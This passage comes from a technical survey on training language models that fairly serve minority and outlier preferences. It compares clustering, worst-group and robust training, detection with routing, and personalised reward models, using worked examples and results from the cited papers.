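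Chakraborty and colleagues use a simpler version with reward models instead of policies. It ignores the types' shares and assigns each user entirely to the type with the highest product, which here is type 2. They tested it on 60 simulated users, 30 from each of two groups with opposite tastes. After the fourth round, every user was in the right cluster. This was an easy case because the groups were equal in size and the algorithm was set to find the correct number of groups.

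A rare type is harder to detect. If type 2 made up 1% of users instead of 20%, the same four choices would raise the probability that the user is type 2 to only 4.5%. It would take about 12 such choices to reach 50%. Being this cautious is reasonable, because most people who look slightly unusual don't belong to a rare type. But it also means most of the evidence from the rare type's members goes towards training the majority's policy.

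The developer must also choose the number of clusters. The algorithm looks for the clusters that best explain all the choices together, so an extra cluster may split the majority in two before it separates out a few unusual people. Chidambaram and colleagues add that the result depends on the starting point and that the algorithm can get stuck in a poor solution.

Someone unlike anyone in the data is still assigned to a cluster, because memberships must add up to one. Suppose there are two equally common types, and such a person makes ten choices. Type 1's policy gives each of those choices a probability of 0.20, and type 2's gives each 0.25. The algorithm then assigns the person a 90% probability of being type 2, even though type 2's policy gives the opposite choice a probability of 0.75 each time. A developer would have to look at the probabilities before step 3 rescales them to notice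 the problem.

Clustering can still do about as well as recorded labels. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 users from survey answers in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions each. They hid the users' countries, trained a set of policies by clustering, and scored each country by the policy that suited it best. Clustering reached 71.0% accuracy for Britain, the smallest group, compared with 68.1% for a single policy and 70.3% for policies trained on the recorded countries. But for Indonesia, the next smallest, it reached 71.5%, below both the single policy (73.2%) and the policies trained on recorded countries (74.0%).

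### Why one comparison per person is not enough

Clustering requires enough information about each person. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if each user chooses between two responses only once, no method can identify the types of preference that exist, even with unlimited users.

The proof extends the first section's example of two opposing camps whose pooled choices look like indifference. If half the users score responses by weighting their features one way, and the other half use exactly opposite weights, each response in every pair is chosen 50% of the time overall. A population divided over something else could produce the same data.

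The problem goes away if each user picks a favourite from three responses. Suppose half the users give responses A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Under the three-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula, the first half pick A 87% of the time, B 12% and C 2% (rounded), and the other half do the reverse. Across all users, A and C each get 44% of the choices and B gets 12%. If everyone were indifferent, each response would get 33%. B does badly because neither half gives it the highest reward, and comparisons of two responses could not reveal this.

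The general result comes from econometrics, where Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012. It shows that choices among three or more options determine how preferences vary across the population, under these assumptions:

- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response.
- The features of the options vary enough, in every direction around zero, to separate one weight from another.
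- People's weights are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see.
- Very large weights are rare enough. Most common distributions, including the normal and the uniform, meet this condition.
- The number of users is unlimited.

A developer can satisfy the third assumption by assigning prompts to annotators at random. Data from ordinary use will usually violate it, because people write their own prompts, and what they ask about is related to what they like. The theorem recovers only the mix of preferences in the population, not the preferences of any particular person.

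Very rare types remain hard to find with a realistic number of users. A type that makes up 0.1% of the population changes the share choosing any option by at most 0.1 percentage points. If 10,000 people answer a question, random error can be about 0.5 points.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, each of whom had one of three personalities and made one choice. Two of the personalities were exact opposites. The table shows the percentage of choices that the best policy for each personality predicted correctly.

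| Training | Personality 1 (30% of users) | Its opposite (30%) | Personality 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Clusters, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Clusters, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Known personalities, plentiful data | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Adding a third response improved results for the two opposed personalities, by 7 and 3 points, and slightly worsened them for the remaining one. Results for all three were still well below what was possible when the personalities were known. So the theorem gives a good reason to show annotators three responses, but the algorithm may not find the right types even when the data are sufficient in principle.

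Mistakes in clustering can also affect how developers measure fairness. Chidambaram and colleagues combined the clusters' policies into one by minimising the largest regret, which was 3.44 in the personality test, compared with 4.14 for an ordinary single policy. But they report regret for four clusters when there were only three personalities, so the clusters can't match the real types exactly. A developer who checks only the clusters' averages won't see the people the algorithm has misplaced.

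Another solution is to ask each person more questions. Under the linear model, enough varied comparisons between two responses will reveal a person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which may be very large for a language model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that with just two comparisons from each person, a developer can partly correct direct preference optimization's error in estimating average reward. The developer doesn't need to know anyone's name or group, only that the two answers came from the same person.

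### Training without any groups

Some developers can't ask users about sensitive traits, or don't know which traits matter. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to protect minorities without identifying them.

People whom a system serves badly tend to stop using it, so they supply less data, and the next version serves the remaining members of their group even worse. Labelling or clustering the data can't protect the people who have left, because they are no longer in it. In one simulation of this feedback loop, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, ordinary training then favoured the other, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost disappeared from the data.

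Their method concentrates on examples with high loss, whoever they came from. It sets a threshold η and minimises the average of

max(loss − η, 0)².

If the threshold η is 1, an example with a loss of 0.8 contributes 0, one with a loss of 1.2 contributes 0.04, and one with a loss of 2 contributes 1. The developer has to assume a minimum size for the smallest group, and a smaller minimum leads to a higher threshold. The method then limits the average loss of every group at least that large, including groups defined by combinations of traits that nobody thought to name. Covering these groups is its main advantage over labels.

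Groups below the minimum size have no such guarantee. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) also studies a simpler version, which minimises the average loss over the worst part of the data, such as the worst tenth. Suppose 1% of examples come from a group with a loss of 5, and the other examples in the worst tenth have a loss of 0.5. The average over the worst tenth is then 0.95, so no group that makes up 10% of the data can have a higher average loss, but the small group's loss is more than five times as high.

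Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained simple word-prediction models on different mixtures of the two and had 1,000 online workers use them to copy tweets. They used the workers' ratings to simulate what would happen as dissatisfied users left. Their method raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 out of 5 under ordinary training to 4.0, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. The majority's results fell slightly. But the researchers assigned each worker to one kind of tweet, so the minority group's ratings didn't necessarily come from people who speak African-American English.

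### Careless answers look like rare preferences

High loss can also come from careless answers, which cause the same prediction errors as rare preferences.

Suppose the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 90% on every pair. Of 10,000 comparisons, 9,300 come from ordinary annotators, who make that choice nine times in ten. Another 200 come from a minority who make the opposite choice nine times in ten, and 500 come from people who answer at random. Ordinary annotators then make the opposite choice 930 times, the minority 180 times and the random annotators 250 times. Each of these 1,360 choices has a loss of 2.3, so a method that selects comparisons by loss will concentrate on them, although only 13% come from the minority.

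Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that high-loss examples created by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group. Zhai and colleagues measured the effect of such errors using a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Worst-case training did worse than ordinary training and was very unstable. After they removed the 1,000 of 5,049 examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, worst-case training became stable and performed well. When they then reversed 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training did only slightly worse, but worst-case training became unstable again and much less accurate.

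Their solution is to discard the small fraction of examples with the highest loss in each training batch and apply worst-case training to the rest. This improved accuracy and stability on the reoffending data, photographs of faces and online comments. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that this method's theoretical guarantees are weak. In one standard setting, its error bound is proportional to ε^(1/4), where ε is the fraction of bad data, compared with ε^(3/4) for other robust methods. With 1% bad data, and ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.32 and 0.03 respectively.

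A more basic problem with preference data is that the discarded comparisons may be the ones that show what outliers want. In the example, averaging each person's loss over many comparisons helps separate the groups, with averages of 0.3 for ordinary annotators, 1.2 for careless ones and 2.1 for the minority. But a filter that removes the people with the highest average loss would remove the minority first. And if the minority agreed with the majority half the time instead of one time in ten, its average loss would be 1.2, the same as for people answering at random. As in detection, repeating some questions would help tell these two groups apart.

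### What each method needs to know

Some methods need information about groups only to train a policy that everyone shares, while others need it again whenever someone uses the system.

| Method | Needed in training | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min training with labels (Chakraborty and colleagues) | each annotator's group | nothing |
| Max-min training with clusters (Chakraborty and colleagues) | which annotator made each choice, number of clusters | nothing |
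| Minimax-regret training with clusters (Chidambaram and colleagues) | which annotator made each choice, number of clusters | nothing |
| Private worst-group training (Cairney-Leeming and colleagues) | each example's group | nothing |
| Training on high-loss examples (Hashimoto and colleagues) | minimum size of the smallest group | nothing |
| The same with a filter (Zhai and colleagues) | minimum group size, fraction to discard | nothing |
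| Group-robust preference optimization (Ramesh and colleagues) | each annotator's group | the user's group |
| Overlapping groups (Brodkey and colleagues) | all of each annotator's groups | all of the user's groups |

When a method needs to know the user's group while it is in use, the user can state it, the developer can store it with the user's account, or the system can guess it. Brodkey and colleagues expect to get the user's group from information that assistants already hold, such as custom instructions, settings and memory of earlier conversations.

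### One answer for everyone, or one for each group

If the policy can identify the user's group, it can answer each group differently, so the groups don't have to compete. Otherwise, every group gets the same answer to a given prompt, or an answer drawn from the same probability distribution.

The difference can be large. In the example with responses A, B and C, the best shared policy under the max-min objective always gave C, and both groups got a reward of 0.60. A policy that was given the user's group could choose A for the majority and B for the minority, with rewards of 0.90 and 0.80, respectively.

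Brodkey and colleagues measured the benefit of knowing the groups by running their algorithm twice, once with the real groups and once with everyone in a single group. Using the real groups lowered the worst group's distortion (lower is better) from 1.25 to 1.08 in the coffee study and from 1.35 to 1.07 in the test with answers to a science question. They also prove that if people's groups are unrelated to their preferences, knowing the groups does not improve the guarantee in the worst case.

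A wrong label can leave someone worse off than no label. In the example, a minority user whom the system mistakes for a majority user gets A, with a reward of 0.20 instead of the 0.60 from C. The minority gains on average only if at least two in three of its labels are right, and even then mislabeled users lose. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* adds that a shared policy may be preferable anyway where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes.

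Some users belong to none of the named groups. With group-robust preference optimization, the developer would have to leave out the group label for these users or use one that doesn't fit, and the training objective covers neither case. Brodkey and colleagues' method can include a group that contains everyone, so that each user belongs to at least one. For a user in no other group, the only guarantee is about the average over the whole population, which can be high even if the policy suits that user badly.

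## When detection serves outliers better than a robust default

Whether guessing a user's group is worthwhile depends on how often the system guesses correctly and how good the shared response would have been. The example with responses A, B and C shows this tradeoff. Its rewards are invented, so the thresholds below are not estimates for real assistants.

### The break-even point

Majority users, who are 80% of the population, get a reward of 0.90 from A, 0.30 from B and 0.60 from C. Minority users get 0.20, 0.80 and 0.60. Suppose the system gives A to everyone except the users it flags, who get B. It flags a share s of minority users (the detection rate) and, by mistake, a share f of majority users (the false alarm rate). The average rewards are then

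- minority: 0.2 + 0.6s
- majority: 0.9 − 0.6f
- all users: 0.76 + 0.12s − 0.48f

As with the group labels in the previous section, detection must correctly identify more than two-thirds of the minority to serve them better than a robust default that always gives C. The majority does better with detection than with C as long as f is below one half. With s at 95% and f at 5%, the error rates assumed earlier for the sequential test, the minority averages 0.77, the majority 0.87 and the whole population 0.85.

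This assumes that a flagged minority user gets a response worth 0.80 to them. The system still has to work out what the user wants and write a suitable response, so the value may be lower. If the response is worth v, the break-even detection rate is 0.4/(v − 0.2). That rate is 80% when v is 0.70, and even perfect detection only matches C when v is 0.60.

Results with real people suggest that v may often be disappointing. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found that people judged personalised responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, although language models acting as judges mostly rated the personalised responses higher. Some of the trouble arose before the models wrote their responses, when they inferred lasting traits from thin evidence. One model inferred from a single translation request that a user was learning French. This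 problem looks fixable. In a small test on 250 inferred traits, a classifier sent unsupported ones back for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. The users weren't selected for unusual tastes, so outliers may have more to gain than these figures suggest.

Personalisation can do harm even when the system has identified the user correctly. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models with and without user profiles and remembered information. On average, including this information worsened results by 45.9% for irrelevant personal references, 41.7% for narrowed information and 61.7% for excessive agreement with the user.

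### A group's average or one person's reward

At 95% detection, minority users average 0.77, but the 5% of them whom the system misses get only 0.20 each. The 5% of majority users who are given B by mistake get 0.30 each. These two groups make up 5% of all users, and all of them would have been better off with C.

So the answer depends on whether the worst-off unit is a group or a person. A developer who compares group averages will choose detection, under which the lower group average is 0.77, while one who looks at the worst-off individual will choose C. Comparing regret leads to the same disagreement, since the largest group regret is 0.03 under detection and 0.30 under C, but the largest individual regret is 0.60 under detection and 0.30 under C.

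A better detector misses fewer people, but each person it misses still loses as much. Under a strict reading of the individual standard, a detector that failed one person in a million would be unacceptable, so a developer might prefer to limit the share of users who end up below 0.60. The result for each minority user also depends on whether errors persist. If the system decides afresh in each conversation and its errors are independent, every minority user will average about 0.77 in the long run. If it decides once and stores the result, the users it misses will lose in every conversation.

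*Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) found a similar conflict in real writing data. Zhang and He trained reward models on individual users' histories and used them to pick the best of several generated texts, measuring quality by word overlap with what the user had actually written. For product reviews, the personal models' scores correlated with quality at 0.43 on average, compared with 0.40 for a pooled model. But for 25% of users (five of only 20), the personal model was nearly useless, with a correlation below 0.1. No user's correlation was that low under the pooled model.

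These failures were more common among users whose candidate texts were all of similar quality, because a model can fit such data fairly well by giving everything nearly the same score. Zhang and He had the model predict both a score μ and a variance σ² for each text, and trained it on

loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²),

where y is the text's measured quality. Dividing by σ² reduces the influence of examples that the model can't predict. With this change, no user had a near-useless model on any of the five tasks. The conflict between average and individual results was therefore partly a fault in the training method. However, these users had the longest histories in the datasets, and the method may do less for people with little data.

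### When the circumstances differ

How much detection can help the minority depends heavily on how good the compromise is. If C were worth c to both groups, the minority would do better under detection only when s exceeded (c − 0.2)/0.6. That threshold is 92% when c is 0.75, and when c is 0.80 detection can't do better than the compromise. The movie reviews that were both positive and short were such a good compromise that detection could add little.

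If no compromise response exists, a shared policy has to alternate between A and B. Choosing A five times in twelve gives each group an average of 0.55, and the break-even detection rate falls to 58%. But an average over many questions matters little to someone who asks one important question.

A compromise can also be hard to find even when one exists. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that balanced two rewards when answering whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. With equal weights, it gave nearly the same answer as with one of the rewards alone. With a split of about 70 to 30, its answer was unlike the one from either reward alone. Equal weights don't guarantee a compromise, so a developer has to read the answers that a weighting produces.

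If the minority is 1% of users instead of 20%, its break-even rate is still two-thirds, because its average reward doesn't depend on its share of users. But C now lowers the reward of 99 users by 0.30 each to raise that of one user by 0.40, and the population average falls from 0.893 under A to 0.60. Detection with s at 95% and f at 5% lowers the average much less, to 0.869. This is still worse than always giving A, because most flags are wrong when outliers are this rare. Each correct flag gains 0.60 and each wrong one loses 0.60, so flagging raises the average only if more than half of the flags are correct. The stricter test described earlier, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, achieves this.

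A new user has supplied no evidence, and flagging new users at random is the same as alternating between A and B. A minority user gets 0.20 while the system gives A and gathers evidence. At one comparison per conversation, the sequential test takes about 14 conversations to reach a decision, and minority users average 0.77 after that. They would need about 47 conversations in total before their overall average passed the 0.60 they would have had from C. PRISM participants had 5.7 conversations on average, so the robust default is clearly better for minority users who use an assistant that little.

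Changing preferences raise the same difficulty repeatedly. Suppose a user alternates between the two groups' tastes, and the system needs about 14 or 15 conversations to detect each change. Even if it makes no other errors, each taste has to last about 35 conversations for detection to beat C. This estimate favours detection, because it assumes the system starts a new test at the moment of each change. Kim and colleagues note that the preference data used for personalisation may shift over time, and Lee and colleagues leave adapting to such shifts for future work. A robust default doesn't have to track a person who moves between the groups it was trained for, though it needs retraining if people develop tastes that none of those groups had.

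### Giving the default to users the system is unsure about

The system can give A or B to users whose group it is confident about, and C to the rest.

If p is the probability that a user belongs to the minority, A has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.7p, B has 0.3 + 0.5p, and C has 0.6. C is best when p is between 43% and 60%. Choosing C in that range resembles C. K. Chow's 1970 rule that a classifier should decline to answer when its risk of error exceeds the penalty for declining.

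A developer who wants to protect the minority will use C more widely than this. To see the effect, suppose the system has six comparisons from each user, about one per conversation for an average PRISM participant. As in the 10:1 experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the pooled reward model predicts 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's. The system counts the model's wrong predictions for each user and uses that count to pick a response. The calculation assumes that the predictions are independent and that the minority is again 20% of users.

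| Response, by number of wrong predictions | Minority | Majority | All users | Users who get the other group's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C for everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| A for 0–3, B for 4–6 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 15% |
| A for 0–2, B for 3–6 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 22% |
| A for 0–2, C for 3, B for 4–6 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 9% |
| A for 0–1, C for 2–3, B for 4–6 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 6% |

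Both three-way rules give each group a higher average than C does. The last one gives the minority the same average as the better of the two detection rules and cuts the share of users who get the other group's response from 22% to 6%, but it lowers the majority's average from 0.76 to 0.72. So three-way routing mainly helps individuals here. It adds little to the group averages because C is only slightly better than a random mixture of A and B.

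More generally, compared with getting C, a minority user gains 0.20 from a correct B and loses 0.40 from a mistaken A, so three-way routing serves the minority better than giving everyone C if it gives B to more than twice as many minority users as it gives A. It serves them better than detection alone if more than a third of the minority users it moves to C would otherwise have got A. By the strictest individual standard, giving everyone C is still best.

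Three-way routing also works well for new users. If they get C until the system is confident about their group, minority users no longer have to wait 47 conversations for a net benefit. Majority users again lose, this time 0.30 per conversation for about 15 conversations. A developer who cared solely about the average would give new users A, because each has only a 20% chance of being in the minority.

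*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides some theory for this kind of routing, in settings such as medicine and advertising. Its algorithm uses half of the data to find the best rule for choosing between two options, along with other rules that do nearly as well. For each of these other rules, it builds a policy that falls back on a safe default wherever that rule disagrees with the best one. It then uses the other half of the data to choose among the policies. A developer of an AI assistant could similarly build several detectors and give C to the users they disagree about.

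They assume that the default is worth slightly more than a random choice between the options, by a margin they call a bonus. The algorithm's shortfall from the best rule that always picks one of the options then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the amount of data, instead of the usual 1/√n. But the bound on the shortfall is inversely proportional to the bonus. In the example, C is worth no more than a coin flip between A and B to majority users and 0.10 more to minority users. The average bonus is therefore only 0.02, so the guarantee would be weak.

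### Confident mistakes

Routing by confidence protects a minority only if the system's errors on that group tend to have low confidence. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, declining half the examples raised the second-worst group's accuracy from 77% to 95%, but the worst group's only from 65% to 75%. On photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier declined more often, because many of its errors in that group had high confidence.

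If the system confidently mistakes a minority user for a majority user, that user gets A, however carefully the developer has designed C. As the section on detection explained, a personalised reward model can assign high certainty to a consistent outlier, so the system should base its confidence partly on how well it has predicted that user's choices.

Jones and colleagues found that training the classifier for the worst-served group first largely solved the problem. Declining to answer then improved accuracy in every group. This is a reason to use worst-group training for the detector as well as the default. Another concern is that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups (*Unequal Uncertainty*, 2025). In the example, the majority would then mostly get A and the minority mostly C. Nobody would do worse than under C, but most of the gains would go to the majority.

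The thresholds also require predicted probabilities that match observed frequencies. On PRISM, the average gap between the two was 8.4 points with a pooled reward model and 2.7 with Lee and colleagues' model. Both averages cover all users' choices, so they don't establish that the probabilities are accurate for outliers.

### Building the default from the groups' own policies

In three-way routing, responses A and B can come from the policies that Chidambaram and colleagues train for each type of user. The default can come from their minimax-regret procedure, MinMax Regret Aggregation (MMRA).

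Besides the full procedure and the lighter approximation, the paper proposes a third version, which trains nothing new and finds the best fixed probabilities for choosing among the types' policies.

This last version takes little compute but can't produce a new compromise. If one type's policy always gives A and the other's always gives B, it can only choose between A and B, and its best option is a coin flip, which gives each group a regret of 0.30. A newly trained policy could also use C and lower the regret to 0.257.

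The tests used the lighter version with simulated users and Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. On survey answers from four countries, MMRA's largest regret across the inferred types was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary direct preference optimization and 3.54 for choosing among the types' policies uniformly at random. On the personality test described earlier, random choice had a largest regret of 6.26, nearly twice MMRA's. These results support training a default instead of picking a specialised policy at random.

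In the survey test, three of the four types had no regret under the shared policy, so by this measure, detecting types and routing them to their own policies could have helped only the fourth. But the measure makes it easier for a shared policy to match a specialised one, because it leaves out the penalty for drifting from the original model, which limited the specialised policies during training. The tests also calculated regret from rewards derived from the policies themselves, and nobody judged the text.

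### What each design costs to run

A robust default requires more computing resources during training but almost no additional resources per user. Based on the timings Chidambaram and colleagues report, their aggregation step took about six hours on eight H100 processors, not counting the earlier training of a policy for each type. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of types. At two bytes per parameter, four 7-billion-parameter policies take up about 56 gigabytes.

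The computing time for detection grows with the number of users and varies widely between methods. Lee and colleagues estimate a user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, not counting the time a language model takes to read the user's comparisons. Methods that fit the weights by optimisation took 83 to 114 milliseconds. For a million users, the total is about ten minutes with Lee and colleagues' method and over 30 hours with the slowest.

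Training a reward model for each person takes far more computation. Zhang and He measured 19 milliseconds per training example on one H100, so a single pass over 500 examples for each of a million users would take that processor about 110 days. Scoring a response with a trained model took 2.3 milliseconds and generating one took 1.5 seconds, so a system that generates 30 candidates and picks the best spends nearly all its time on generation.

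| Design | Comparisons from each user | Stored for each user | Behaviours to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robust default | none | nothing | one |
| Three-way routing between A, B and C | about 14 for a confident choice | a group label and a running total | three, plus the routing |
| Re-weighted reward functions | about 10–30 | a few weights | as many as there are combinations of weights |
| A separate reward model | over 500 | a model or a small add-on to one | one per user |

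The work of auditing may be harder to reduce. A developer can have people review one policy closely and try to provoke it into harmful behaviour, but can't do this for a million variants. User profiles alone changed the behaviour of the 13 models mentioned above, so even a system with a single policy needs testing with different kinds of remembered information.

A small set of policies is a practical compromise. The algorithm that Kim and colleagues propose looks for the smallest set that includes a nearly optimal policy for every weighting of a fixed list of rewards. It lays out a grid of possible weightings and trains a policy for one of them. It then calculates which other weightings that policy serves well enough, and trains another only for those that still lack a good policy. Finally, it removes redundant policies. In one test with four rewards, the grid had 14,911 weightings, but the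 algorithm trained only 11 or 12 policies and kept five. Across four tasks, the largest sets it produced had three to six policies.

A developer could audit each of these thoroughly and route users among them. But the guarantee covers only non-negative weightings of the listed rewards, so it can leave out the same outliers that reward factorisation with non-negative weights does.

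## Personalised models trained with extra weight on badly served users

A personalised reward model has parts specific to each user and parts that all users share. If most of the training data comes from people with common tastes, the shared parts mainly capture what those people care about, which leaves little that can be adapted to an unusual user. Developers can counter this by giving badly served users more influence over the shared parts. Training then emphasises these users, as in worst-group methods, and the model still adapts to each person after training.

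### Personalised models still favour common preferences

Zhao and colleagues use a "support rate" to measure how common a user's preferences are. For each of the user's comparisons, they find the share of other users who would make the same choice, then average these shares. They also check how strongly a reward model's accuracy depends on the support rate.

In a test with 100 simulated PersonalLLM users, a pooled reward model was on average 7.7 points less accurate for every ten points of lost support. Two personalised methods did about the same, with differences of 7.4 points for variational preference learning and 8.0 for Group Preference Optimization. A third, P-RLHF, reduced the difference to 5.2 points. It learns a short list of numbers for each user and puts it in front of the text the reward model reads.

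A model can receive information about the user and still learn mostly what the majority likes. A rare preference affects only a few of the comparisons in the average loss, so learning to use the information that would reveal it reduces the loss only slightly.

This measure, like the test of agreement with the majority, needs several users to judge the same pair, which is easy to arrange only with simulated users.

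### Learning a starting point that adapts quickly

Meta Reward Modeling, from *One Adapts to Any*, is a form of reward factorisation, and its main experiments used only two shared reward functions. Instead of fitting each user's weights from scratch, the method learns a set of starting weights, w₀, from which a few answers are enough to reach a good fit. It trains on a small batch of users at a time:

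1. Give each user the starting weights w₀.
2. Adjust the weights with one training step on a tenth of the user's comparisons.
3. Compute the loss on the user's other comparisons, using the adjusted weights.
4. Change w₀ and the shared functions to reduce this loss across the batch.

The loss in step 3 measures how well the model serves a user after adapting to them. A user with unusual tastes therefore has a low loss as long as the model can adapt to those tastes quickly from w₀.

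Some users still have a high loss after adaptation, and the method gives them more weight in step 4. If L_i is the loss of user i, training minimises

Σ σ((L_i − τ)/γ) × L_i,

where σ is the logistic function. The threshold τ separates the hardest users in the batch from the rest, and developers choose what fraction ρ of users should lie above it. The number γ controls how sharply the weight changes around the threshold.

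Suppose three users have losses of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.7, and γ is 0.5. Their weights are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, so the user with the highest loss counts one and a half times as much as the user with the lowest. This is much milder than max-min training, which would put all the weight on the first user.

The main experiments used a ρ of one half and batches of two users. Each user is therefore judged hard or not by comparison with one other user, drawn at random, so someone of average difficulty gets extra weight about half the time.

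### Small gains on real people's choices

The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly for people whose data was not used in training. Each person first supplied some comparisons, which were used to adapt the method to them. All the methods built on the same existing reward model or on a language model of the same size.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
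| Pooled reward model | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| Variational preference learning | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| PAL (mixtures of prototypes) | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| LoRe (non-negative weights on shared functions) | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| SynthesizeMe (written description of the user) | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 69.0 |

On PRISM, only one of the five earlier personalised methods outperformed the pooled model, by 0.3 points. Meta Reward Modeling outperformed the pooled model by 0.7 points, or 1.0 with a newer underlying reward model. Personalisation helped more often on TL;DR, where each new user supplied 50 comparisons.

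These comparisons depend heavily on implementation. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.0% for its method on new PRISM users, ten points above its pooled model. The later experiment divided the data the same way, but LoRe scored 63.1%, below the pooled model. An eight-point difference for the same method makes it hard to draw conclusions from gains of less than one point.

Results on another benchmark are mixed. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,830 questions with information about what each asker wanted from the answer. For each question, they generated one response that met these criteria and one that avoided them. Variational preference learning beat a pooled model by 9.8 and 6.1 points in two subject areas and lost by 1.1 in the third. PAL was close to chance in all three. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose language model given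 no information about the user, beat every personalised model, with 72% to 76% accuracy. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to modify methods designed to learn from several. People also rated the rejected responses as slightly less helpful, so a model could get some answers right without any information about the user.

### How much the extra weight contributes

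*One Adapts to Any* also tested the method on PRISM with each part removed. The worst tenth here is the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy.

| Version | All new users | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Without extra weight on hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| With a single network instead of shared functions | 63.8% | 37.2% |
| Without the learned starting point | 63.1% | 36.1% |

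Most of the benefit came from the learned starting point, and the extra weight had the smallest effect. Removing the extra weight lowered the result for the worst-served tenth of users by 0.7 points, slightly less than the typical variation between random divisions of the data. Averaging over 20 divisions makes the estimate more precise than that comparison suggests, but the divisions all use data from the same people.

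Concentrating on very few users lowered accuracy. With batches of eight users, setting ρ to one tenth gave lower accuracy than setting it to one half, both overall and for the worst tenth. A tenth of eight users is about one person, so the hardest user in each batch dominated the update. Srewa and colleagues similarly found that training only on the worst-served group did worse than giving badly served groups extra weight.

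Increasing the batch size up to eight helped the worst-served tenth of users, but overall accuracy fell steadily as the batches grew. A larger batch gives a better idea of which users in the whole population are hard to fit, but makes training less stable.

### One specialist per group, merged into a single model

PAFO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, takes a different approach. It first trains a separate reward model for each group, then teaches a single model to imitate all of them:

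1. Train a personalised reward model on everyone's comparisons. Because the majority dominates the data, this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Train copies of it further on each minority group's comparisons to produce the minority specialists.
3. Start the final model from one of the minority specialists.
4. For each comparison, use the specialist for that user's group to predict the choice, and train the final model to match both this prediction and the user's actual choice.

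The loss in step 4 is

α × (loss on the actual choice) + (1 − α) × (mismatch with the specialist's prediction).

Suppose a minority user picks response A. If the minority's specialist gives that choice an 88% probability and the final model gives it 50%, both terms raise the final model's estimate. If the specialist gives it only 20%, perhaps because the user made a mistake, the second term pulls the estimate down. A specialist can therefore limit the effect of careless answers while protecting a preference that its group shares.

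The final model uses a learned list of numbers for each user and some of their past choices, so it requires the user's identity but not their group. The tests used new comparisons from people who were already in the training data, so they don't establish how well PAFO serves new users.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on PersonalLLM and DSP, a dataset in which each response comes in several styles. Of the 500 DSP users they simulated, 60% favoured one common style, 25% favoured another, and 5% favoured each of three rare styles. In PersonalLLM, the minority was the 15% of users with the lowest support rates. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

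| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| P-RLHF with a fairness penalty | 71.3 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
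| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |

On DSP, PAFO's minority accuracy is 43 points higher than the pooled model's, but 38 of those points come from P-RLHF, the personalised model on which PAFO builds. On PersonalLLM, P-RLHF accounts for 14 of the 18 points gained. PAFO's own training procedure adds just under five points on each dataset, with no loss to the majority.

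The reweighting baseline is also personalised. Zhao and colleagues took P-RLHF and multiplied the loss on each minority comparison by 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3. Even a factor of 1.3 raises the minority's share of the total weight only from 15% to 19%, and giving the two groups equal influence would take a factor of 5.7. The experiment is therefore a fair test of mild reweighting, but a larger factor might still match PAFO's result for the minority, though it would probably harm the majority more.

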